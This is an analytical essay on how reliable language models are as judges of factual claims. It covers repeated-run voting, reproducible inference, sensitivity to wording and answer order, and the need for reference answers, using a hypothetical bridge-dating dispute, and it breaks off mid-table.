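Majority voting over repeated runs makes it more likely that the judge returns its usual verdict on a claim, whether or not that verdict is right. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the judge's verdicts approach an even split. A judge that is right 60% of the time needs about 65 runs before its majority is right 95% of the time, and one that is right 55% of the time needs about 270.

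This explains why the number of runs needed in *The Coin Flip Judge?* depended so much on the question. On average, the majority of 11 runs matched the judge's own 50-run verdict 95% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a single run. The half of the questions with steadier verdicts needed only 3 runs, while 50 were not enough for the rest. Yagubyan calls the mismatches "incorrect" outcomes, but the study had no ground truth. If a judge accepted the false Kelmouth claim in nine runs out of ten, the majority of three runs would match its usual verdict 97% of the time, even though that verdict is wrong.

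In real sets of claims, the judge usually gets some claims right and others wrong. If it is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the claims and 40% of the time on the rest, a single run is 80% accurate and a majority vote of five runs is 86% accurate. With more runs, accuracy slowly falls back towards 80%, because the majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right on the first group and wrong on the second.

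Haldar and Hockenmaier measured only small gains from majority voting. If Qwen3-32B had been equally likely to make a mistake on every summary, with independent mistakes in each run, a majority of three would have raised its accuracy from 79.4% to about 89%. It reached 80.6%, so most of its mistakes must have recurred across runs. They also conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, but for each judge the drop was no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. A run without sampling is probably about as accurate as any other single run, but it misses the small gain from voting.

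Voting across repeated runs has even less effect when the runs already agree. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), which used a scoring prompt from Khan Academy, agreement between runs had a κ of 0.89 to 0.97. The paper attributes this to stable scoring patterns, "correct or not", which leave little for a vote to change. *LLM Judges as Raters* similarly concludes that repeating the scoring of essays "sharpens a biased estimate". Errors that recur in one model need a different remedy, such as a vote across different models.

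In a dispute, the parties also have to fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise the loser can keep asking for another run until the verdict changes. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the party that is wrong has a 67% chance of winning at least one of five runs. Zhu and Zhang rule out the same practice in research, along with dropping runs that disagree and choosing to use a majority vote after seeing the results.

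### What a reproducible verdict is worth

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the parts of the software that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add them in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The new software is slower, though. A test with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new software and 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

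The approach does not always give identical results. Zhu and Zhang ran their ranking test on their own server with software of this kind. Well-formed rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet, but only 89% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. Anyone who promises reproducible verdicts therefore has to test the server under a realistic load. Changing the hardware or software version can also alter the results.

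Suppose the Kelmouth museum runs the judge and the local historical society loses the dispute. If the museum publishes the exact prompt, the documents, the model's weights and the software settings, the society can run the judge itself on similar hardware. On a properly tested system, it should get the same text word for word. A different result would suggest that the museum had changed the prompt, left out a document or used another model. If a document is missing, the society can add it and rerun the judge to see whether the verdict changes.

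Verdicts sampled at a temperature above 0 can still be reproduced. A number called a seed determines the random draws, and software that gives the same probabilities every time will make the same draws from the same seed. The museum and the society could agree on five seeds beforehand and take the majority verdict, and either could replay every run. If the museum chose the seeds alone, it could try hundreds and publish the five that gave the verdicts it wanted.

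This kind of audit is much weaker when the judge is a hosted model whose weights are secret. The society can send the same prompt to the same model name, but a different verdict might be ordinary server noise. The provider's identifying codes don't settle whether it is. Zhu and Zhang received 19 different codes from OpenAI in one day of testing, and pairs of runs with the same code agreed slightly less often (85%) than pairs with different codes (88%). DeepSeek's code never changed, yet its rankings matched only 88% of the time. If the judge searched the web, the museum would also have to save the pages it found.

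A successful replay proves that the judge produced the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 physics essays six times at temperature 0. Its rankings of the essays resembled each other far more than they resembled the human ranking. Their correlation with the human ranking ranged from −0.07 to 0.26, where 0 means no relationship. A student who appealed against one of these marks would probably get a similar mark again, which would not show whether the first was fair.

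Reproducible software can also hide how close a decision was. In the example with probabilities of 50.0025% and 49.9975%, it would return "correct" every time, so the judge would look consistent to the losing party. Publishing the probabilities would reveal the near-tie if the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. For a judge that reasons first, the parties would need to see how its verdicts split across several sampled runs.

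Lau argues that even a consistently wrong judge is reliable in a useful sense, because users can learn to disregard it. That may work for a company that checks a sample of verdicts against known answers, but the historical society has only one verdict and can't tell from the judge's consistency whether to disregard it.

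## Whether wording, order and context change the verdict

Anyone who asks a model to judge a factual question must choose the wording, the order of any answers, and what else to include in the prompt. These choices do not change the facts, such as the date a bridge opened. If they change the verdict, the person who writes the prompt has some control over the outcome, even without hiding any evidence.

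### Separating wording from noise

Wording sensitivity is how often a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings of the same instruction, minus its repeat agreement, which is how often it gives the same verdict when the prompt is unchanged. Repeat agreement is subtracted because judges also contradict themselves on identical prompts. If both rates are 90%, the difference is 0 and there is no sign that the rewording made the judge less consistent. A negative difference means that rewording changes verdicts more often than repetition does.

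Some algebra shows when this measure misleads. Suppose a judge calls a claim correct with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two runs with the same wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² or q² + (1 − q)², and repeat agreement is the average of these. Subtracting it leaves

−(p − q)²

A judge that always answers "correct" under one wording and always "incorrect" under the other scores −1 on that claim. A judge whose probability of answering "correct" moves from 0.6 to 0.4 also changes its usual verdict, but it scores only −0.04. If this second judge ran at temperature 0 and gave its verdict without reasoning, it would always choose the more likely label and would score −1 too. Noise therefore makes a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is.

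*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, a program for running models as agents. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let the researchers set the temperature. On factual statements, the model run directly had a repeat agreement of 1.000 and an agreement across wordings of 0.956, a difference of −0.044. In the harness, the judge was less stable in both respects, with figures of 0.910 and 0.900, yet the difference shrank to −0.010.

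Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a difference when repeat agreement is below 0.90. That rule would not have excluded this case, so publishing both agreement figures along with the difference is safer.

### Twenty-five judges, two wordings each

The September 2026 version of *JudgeSense* has 880 items. They include 250 factual statements from TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions, and 250 summaries that the judge rates for coherence from 1 to 5. In another 250 items, the judge picks which of two passages is more relevant to a search, and in the remaining 130 it picks the better of two chatbot replies.

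Each judge evaluated every item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the question. The statement being judged stayed the same. One pair of wordings for factual items was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." All the judges ran at temperature 0 except Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept the setting.

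The table shows nine of the 25 judges. A dash marks a repeat agreement below 0.90.

| Judge | Facts: across wordings | Facts: repeats | Facts: difference | Coherence: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.980 | 0.992 | −0.012 | −0.110 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.976 | 0.992 | −0.016 | −0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.960 | 0.990 | −0.030 | −0.180 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.956 | 1.000 | −0.044 | −0.206 |
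| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.952 | 1.000 | −0.048 | −0.220 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.992 | −0.044 | −0.072 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.888 | 0.908 | −0.020 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.884 | 0.998 | −0.114 | −0.332 |
| Magistral Small | 0.804 | 0.944 | −0.140 | −0.124 |

Llama 3.3 70B gave the same factual verdict on every repeat but changed its verdict on 12 of the 250 statements when the wording changed. Measuring only agreement across repeats would not have revealed this inconsistency.

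Rewording the question changed about one verdict in nine for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of Llama's changes came from the wording, but DeepSeek's verdicts changed almost as often when the same question was repeated word for word. Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs might therefore make DeepSeek's verdicts more consistent, but it would do almost nothing for Llama's.

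The average difference on factual statements was −0.057, excluding one judge with low repeat agreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat 0.02 as the smallest difference that matters in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. The factual average exceeded this threshold in magnitude even after they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company.

Coherence ratings moved about three times as much as factual verdicts, by −0.181 on average. They used a five-point scale, which leaves more room for small changes, and most of the changes were by a single point. When the researchers merged 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average shrank to −0.074, close to the factual figure. So factual verdicts moved less mainly because they had only two labels. Two labels can also hide a change, because a judge at temperature 0 whose probability of "yes"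 drops from 0.95 to 0.60 still answers "yes" and is scored as perfectly stable. Among the two-label tasks, relevance and preference verdicts moved less than factual ones, by −0.034 and −0.045 on average.

The first version of *JudgeSense* had serious faults, and the researchers withdrew it after review. They had written its 75 items into the program but described them as taken from existing benchmarks. The right answer came first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect. One factual instruction asked whether the response contained errors, so a consistent judge had to switch from "yes" to "no" and was then counted as contradicting itself. All three judges came from one company, and the researchers concluded from the similarity between them that the task mattered more than the choice of judge, a conclusion they have since dropped.

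In the new version, the right answer comes first exactly half the time, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would score about 50%. But no independent reviewer has checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. "Factually correct" and "accurate" are close in meaning, but a judge might reasonably treat a true but misleading statement differently under each. None of the 25 judges is an OpenAI model.

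### Larger changes to the instruction

Rewording a prompt can change the verdict a judge usually gives, as well as its verdicts on individual runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 runs of each, and the majority verdict differed between the prompts on several questions.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, also subtracted the effect of rerunning when testing bigger changes to the judge's instructions. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts at temperature 0. Rerunning the same comparison changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed it on 26.9%, which is 6.7 points more than the average for reruns of the two versions. Asking for only a label, without reasoning, and dropping some other instructions changed it on 41.6%, or 28.2 points more than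 the corresponding rerun average. Most of those changes were from a win or loss to a tie.

Yorke's new instructions changed the judge's task, so these figures overstate the effect of wording alone. As with repeated runs, the changes in outcome largely cancelled out, and the accuracy-first instruction moved the overall score by only half a point out of 100. Most of the changes were also in close cases. A plain rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that another run had scored as a tie, but only about 5% of those with a strong preference.

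Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model from educational testing to separate the effect of wording on ratings from noise. They added typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the prompt and estimated the underlying quality of each item. They report two scores. The first measures how much the meaning of a rating shifts between versions of the prompt, and they accept values below 0.10. The second is the share of the variation that reflects real differences in quality, which should be above 0.70.

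When judging whether summaries were consistent with their sources, GPT-4o could tell good summaries from bad ones (0.91), and the meaning of its ratings depended little on the prompt (0.05, where lower is better). GPT-4o-mini was nearly as good at telling them apart (0.88), but the meaning of its ratings depended heavily on the prompt (0.92). Gemini 2.5 depended little on the prompt (0.07) but was much worse at telling good summaries from bad ones (0.55). Clearer wording might therefore help GPT-4o-mini but would do little for Gemini.

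### Swapping two answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* used the same swap test for position bias as Norman and colleagues, on 650 questions with six answers each. (Its test suite, SAGE, is unrelated to the searching judge of the same name.) For each question, the judge saw all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

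The study also looked for contradictory (intransitive) preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. For each question, the researchers counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent. The table covers only the factual questions and compares this count with the number of pairs, out of 15, whose verdict depended on the order.

| Judge | Easy: order-dependent pairs | Easy: changes needed | Hard: order-dependent pairs | Hard: changes needed |
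|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 1.80 | 1.82 | 6.50 | 6.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.25 | 2.29 | 8.19 | 8.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.06 | 3.20 | 8.39 | 8.51 |

The number of verdict changes needed to remove the contradictions is almost equal to the number of order-dependent pairs, each of which needs at least one change because its two verdicts conflict. On factual questions, then, the study's results show little inconsistency beyond the effect of swapping the answers, although the study presents contradictory rankings as a second, deeper failure of logic.

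Even the order-dependent pairs are not all due to position bias, because the judges ran at their default temperatures and the study did not subtract the changes that repetition alone would have caused. In the hard set, many of the six answers to a factual question may also have been equally correct, and a judge that switches between two correct answers has not made a factual mistake.

When the judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, the share of pairs whose verdict depended on order fell modestly, by 16.1%. Some of the inconsistency therefore came from criteria that shifted between pairs.

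Different graduate students judged the answers in each order, and they disagreed on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures across all question types were lower, at 7.2% and 25.0%, but the students' figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

### Longer answers and better prose

A judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, therefore count a judge as robust only if both verdicts are right. They had GPT-4o write a flawed version of each of 2,092 correct answers, planting one error such as an invented statistic or a missing condition. Seven judges compared the two versions in both orders to pick the better one. The researchers then tested the effect of length by padding only the flawed answer to about twice its size, and the effect of style by rewriting both answers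 in more formal prose.

These are the results for five of the judges, in per cent.

| Judge | Order swapped: same verdict | Order swapped: same and right | Flawed answer padded: same verdict | Flawed answer padded: same and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 85.3 |
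| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict in 80.9% of the order swaps, but was right in both orders in only 61.0%. Accepting its verdict only when both orders agreed would have given 75% accuracy (61.0 / 80.9), barely better than the 71% from a single order. The same rule would have given 98% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreement across orders is therefore good evidence of a correct verdict only when the judge is already accurate.

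Padding changed more verdicts than swapping did, especially for the weaker judges. This seems to conflict with the finding by Norman and colleagues that judges have almost no preference for longer answers. The prompt may explain this, because it asked for the more "accurate, complete, and reliable" answer. A judge could take the extra text as a sign of completeness and miss the planted error. A prompt that asked only which answer was factually correct might reduce the effect. More formal prose had much less effect, and every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of those pairs.

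Pairs built to mislead are much harder for the judges. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested them on JudgeBench-Pro, a version of JudgeBench with misleading cues added to the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in both orders on 66.4% of the ordinary pairs but only about 16% of the misleading ones. The second figure may be more relevant to disputes, because each party has an incentive to write its answer in the style the judge favours.

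*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the American research organisation RAND for running many of these tests together. The software changes the spacing of answers, paraphrases them, or makes them longer or shorter, none of which should change the verdict. It also submits unchanged duplicates and writes versions that should reverse the verdict.

One study used a program to test four judges on student essays and three sets of safety tests, and found none that was reliable throughout. It concludes that changes in layout do more damage than paraphrasing, but the evidence for this is weak because most tests used only about ten samples. On the essays, judges gave the expected score after 35.0% to 52.5% of layout changes and 60.0% of paraphrases, but on only 37.5% of unchanged duplicates. Layout is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, since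 the judges did about as badly when nothing had changed. On one of the safety sets, paraphrasing did more damage than layout changes, with figures of 57.5% for paraphrases and 72.5% to 82.5% for layout.

The score also counts a stable but wrong verdict as a failure, so it mixes accuracy with consistency. The program is still useful because the duplicates give developers the baseline they need for the subtraction.

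### Other people's answers in the prompt

A judge may see more than the answer it has to assess, such as what other AI agents said in a group discussion of the question. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether seeing other views affects the judge. They had a model answer a question, showed it the views of six invented people, and asked it to answer again. The six views were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Six judges then rated the final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the six views in the prompt.

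Judges rated the same answer differently depending on the views shown with it, but the direction of the change varied by model. On TruthfulQA questions, the odds that Mistral 7B would give a higher rating nearly doubled when it was shown six correct views and nearly halved when it was shown six wrong ones. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B instead rated answers higher beside wrong views and lower beside correct ones. Qwen 2.5 7B's ratings hardly changed on these questions.

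The reason for the reversal is unclear. An answer may look better next to six bad ones. But the wrong views also raised the estimated rate at which the models writing the answers endorsed the false claim, from 14.2% to 32.6%. Some judges may therefore have rated false answers higher because six people appeared to agree with those answers. The statistical model did not include whether an answer agreed with the views beside it, so it cannot separate these explanations.

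Extra context can also help. When Guerra and colleagues gave four small open models a reference answer, the models rated answers known to be correct at 4 or 5 in 97.5% of cases, up from 73.3% without it. Stronger judges may need the help less. A reference or a document should affect the verdict because it is evidence about whether the claim is true, unlike the six views, whose side the researchers had chosen in advance.

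### One pair of answers, two wordings, two orders

Suppose the Kelmouth museum says the bridge opened in 1931 and the historical society says 1934. They show a judge the same two answers each time and ask either "Which answer is factually correct?" or "Which answer is accurate?" They try each question with the answers in both orders and run each of the four combinations ten times. The table gives invented counts of the runs in which the judge chose 1934.

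| Wording | 1934 shown first | 1931 shown first |
|---|---|---|
| "factually correct" | 10 | 9 |
| "accurate" | 10 | 3 |

Changing the wording made no difference when 1934 came first, but it lowered the count from 9 to 3 when 1931 came first. Chance alone would produce such a gap only about once in fifty tries. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, wording sensitivity is −(0.9 − 0.3)² = −0.36 with 1931 first and 0 with 1934 first. A test that always put 1934 first would have missed this sensitivity, and a test that used only the first wording would have found almost no position bias.

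Running each combination once would not be enough either. With probabilities of 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.3 of choosing 1934, the judge would choose it all four times in 27% of such tests, and the parties would wrongly think its verdict was stable.

The judge chose 1934 in 32 of the 40 runs, but this 80% is not the probability that 1934 is right. It depends on which prompts the parties tried, and the last combination alone would have given 30%. The table also does not show which date is right, because a judge misled by the old newspapers could produce the same pattern with the dates exchanged.

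No single run should settle the parties' dispute, because a change unrelated to the bridge might have reversed the verdict. They could ask about each date separately to remove the effect of order. If the judge then accepts both dates, or its verdicts still change with the wording, its parametric knowledge is a poor basis for a decision. The parties would then do better to give the judge a dated report of the first traffic crossing, since trying more wordings would only measure the instability more precisely.

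## How capable the judge must be

No wording of the question will help a judge that learned nothing about the Kelmouth Bridge in training. This points to a more general limit, that a judge cannot grade an answer to a question it could not answer itself. If that is right, model judges are weakest on the hard questions where people most want one, and nobody should rely on an older model to judge a newer, better one. The argument has three steps:

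1. Without outside help, a judge has grounds to reject a wrong answer only if it knows the right answer or can see a flaw in the wrong one.
2. On a question beyond its ability, the judge has neither.
3. Its verdict on such a question therefore depends on how plausible the answer looks.

A judge that knows nothing about a bridge cannot tell whether the statement "The bridge opened in 1931" is true. But the judge can reject "It opened in 1931, after repairs that lasted until 1934", because that statement contradicts itself.

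Step 1 requires slightly too much, and step 2 can fail too, because a judge may be unable to answer a question and still know enough to reject a particular wrong answer. To reject an answer, the judge only has to exclude one possibility, not identify the correct one. For example, a judge that can't give the opening year may still have learned that ferries were the only way across in 1932, which is enough to rule out 1931.

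### Checking can be easier than answering

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm the result. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use factorisation as an example of a task where checking is much easier than solving. The advantage depends on what the answer claims, though. If it claims that 8,633 is prime, the judge has to find a factor to reject it, which is the original problem. Similarly, a judge with the transcript of a speech can quickly confirm that a minister used certain words in it, but it would need every speech to confirm that the minister never used them.

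Models often recognise facts that they cannot recall, even facts that cannot be calculated, such as the date a bridge opened. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answers collapsed, while their ability to tell true from false declined more slowly.

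The same gap appears in larger models with real facts. When asked for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and that Alice is right. If the model checks each score separately, and the two verdicts are independent, the possible outcomes are:

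| Accepted score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When the model accepts exactly one score, it is right 97% of the time, but requiring this leaves 27% of disputes without a winner.

These figures also show that a judge can check at least some facts it cannot recall. The model was 84% accurate at checking scores, averaged over true and false ones. Even if it made no mistakes on the half of the games whose scores it could recall, it must have been about 68% accurate on the other half, where guessing would give 50%.

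But 68% is a poor basis for settling a dispute, and a real opponent might offer a more believable score than the altered ones in the test. Davidson and colleagues found that plausibility matters, as step 3 predicts. They asked models which song held a given place in the American pop charts in a given week. The models were significantly worse at rejecting a song that had held the same place a week or so earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

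Recognition helps most with moderately familiar facts. Models could both recall and check recent closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources report, but could do neither for many winning lottery numbers. Facts that change cause a different problem. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their small models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers when checking them, so as judges they would tell both parties that they were right.

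### Does solving ability predict judging ability?

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge each other's answers without seeing reference answers. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but the relationship depended on a problem's difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models solved it.

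Judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. It levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems and barely rose on hard problems of the other types. Accuracy on easy problems improved fastest among models that already solved about 90% of them.

The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. On the hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where the judge rejected a correct answer. Step 3 therefore needs a correction, because a judge that isn't capable enough for the problem may reject a correct answer that differs from its own wrong one, as well as accept a wrong answer that looks plausible.

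The judges were GPT-4o and models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and "hard" meant hard for them. A current model would find many of these problems easy, so the 65% plateau is not a permanent limit. A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge an answer to it, since Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 accept a wrong answer to a problem that it could solve.

### *No Free Labels*

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the argument directly by recording whether each judge could answer the questions it was judging. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was how a two-year telephone lease with three unequal payments affects a company's accounts at the end of the first year. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench after correcting the reference answers, which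 GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of the 40 answers were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response and counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. They marked single responses and also chose between a correct and an incorrect response. Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference.

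The table shows κ between the judges and the human markers, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | Pairs: no reference | Pairs: own answer | Pairs: human answer | Single: no reference | Single: human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
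| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
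| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with people less on questions it had answered wrongly. The pairs give a clearer comparison because each has exactly one correct response, so uneven labels can't lower κ. GPT-4o's κ fell from 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.30 on those it had answered wrongly. Ignoring ties, this means its rate of picking the correct response fell from 89% to 65%. Phi 4 did no better than chance on the questions it had answered wrongly.

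Using its own answer as the reference helped each judge when that answer was right and usually made it worse when the answer was wrong. Human-written answers restored most of the lost agreement, so the responses could be marked. These answers also made up for a large difference in ability between judges. On single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.54 and 0.56 with human answers, higher than GPT-4o's 0.46 and 0.16 without them. Each judge got different questions wrong, so these scores cover different questions, but Krumdick and colleagues report that the smaller judge also did better on the same set of responses.

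An expert can save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing a reference from scratch, but somebody still has to know whether the answer is right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges averaged a κ of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers after people had verified them, and 0.46 with no reference. With deliberately wrong references, it fell to 0.21.

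The split probably exaggerates the effect of ability a little, because the judges also marked their own responses and were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. This bias may explain some of the low agreement on questions a judge had got wrong. One attempt at each question is also a noisy test of whether a model can answer it.

### Newer judges, with and without the answer

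The judges in *No Free Labels* are old, but a much newer one also depends on reference answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. The reference answers were statistics that the researchers had calculated from a dataset. Without them, the judge's κ fell from 0.982 to 0.557 and it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. That κ and rejection rate imply that it also accepted about 11% of the wrong ones. Greater general ability would not have helped, because Claude had not seen the data needed to calculate the statistics.

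In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 92.2% of plans written by AI agents when it had a reference and on 80.8% when it did not. Detailed marking criteria also helped in *FrontierFinance* (2026), raising the correlation between a judge's scores and those of finance experts from 0.204 to 0.627.

If a reference replaces the judge's own ability, strong and weak judges should give similar marks when both have one. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. When they had the official marking guides, 95.6% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers and only 0.2% from differences between the judges. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave much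 the same scores.

Lin then removed parts of the guides for twelve of the questions. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges, was 0.880 with the full guide, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither. Scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks without the official answer. The judges still separated good answers from weak ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but the gaps between scores shrank to about a third of their former size on questions that only the official answer could settle.

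Lin's title overstates the result. Even the cheapest judge was a capable 2026 model, so the test does not show how weak a judge can be. No person marked the models' answers. The judges might have shared some errors, although they gave nearly full marks to the official answers and no marks to blank sheets.

Two other studies also suggest that the choice of judge matters less when judges have a reference. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three small judges with reference solutions led to the same conclusions about which models were better on 615 questions. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), where judges marked legal research against a list of required points, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts about equally (κ of 0.715 and 0.726). The same two models had very different scores on JudgeBench, where judges get no reference.

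A document can also stand in for a judge's own knowledge, but the judge still has to find the relevant sentence, understand it and decide whether to trust the source.

A reference answer is less useful when several answers are acceptable. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, notes that one model judge grading answers to German legal cases disagreed with people most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's. A judge needs legal ability of its own to see that an unfamiliar argument is sound.

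More reasoning can help a judge without a reference, but only if the judge can work out the answer, as with an equation. It can't recover a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score. In Lin's test, more effort brought GPT-5.6 Luna's scores closer to the marks that the judges gave with the full guide. Davidson and colleagues tested recall and found that more reasoning did not meaningfully improve models' overall accuracy at answering or checking. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

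### Why a weaker judge saves little human work

A judge that is too unreliable for individual verdicts could still help estimate how often a model is right, if a correction removed the judge's errors. However, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

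Let s be 1 if people mark an answer correct and 0 if they mark it incorrect, and let j be the judge's verdict, coded the same way. The model's accuracy, b, is the average of s. With n human labels and no judge, the variance of the estimate is b(1 − b)/n. As a formula, PPI++, the correction that Fiedler tested, is

estimate = (average s in the sample) + λ × (average j in the full set − average j in the sample)

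The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. If the full set is very large, the best λ reduces the variance to

(1 − ρ²) × b(1 − b)/n

where ρ is the correlation between s and j. Human labels alone would need a sample 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large to give the same precision. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better with the same data, so the remaining task is to find out how large ρ² can be.

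They do this with calculus, but there is a shorter proof. Let A be the share of answers on which the judge agrees with people, and assume that A is at least 0.5 and no more than b. Someone who sees only the judge's verdict has four ways to guess the human label:

- follow the verdict, which is wrong for a share 1 − A of answers;
- reverse it, which is wrong for a share A;
- always guess "correct", which is wrong for a share 1 − b;
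- always guess "incorrect", which is wrong for a share b.

Because A is no more than b, none of these beats always guessing "correct", so the lowest possible error rate is 1 − b.

Now take all the answers that received one particular verdict, and let r be the share of them that are correct. The variance of s within this group is r(1 − r), which is always at least half of the smaller of r and 1 − r. That smaller number is the error rate of the best guess for the group. Averaged over both verdicts, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by the original variance, b(1 − b), gives

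1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b)

The judge can therefore multiply the value of the human labels by at most 2b, which is never more than 2.

If a model is right on 90% of questions and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the model's answers, the saving depends on which mistakes the judge makes. The judge in the last row is more accurate than the model, so the limit does not apply.

| Judge's errors per 100 answers | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
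|---|---|
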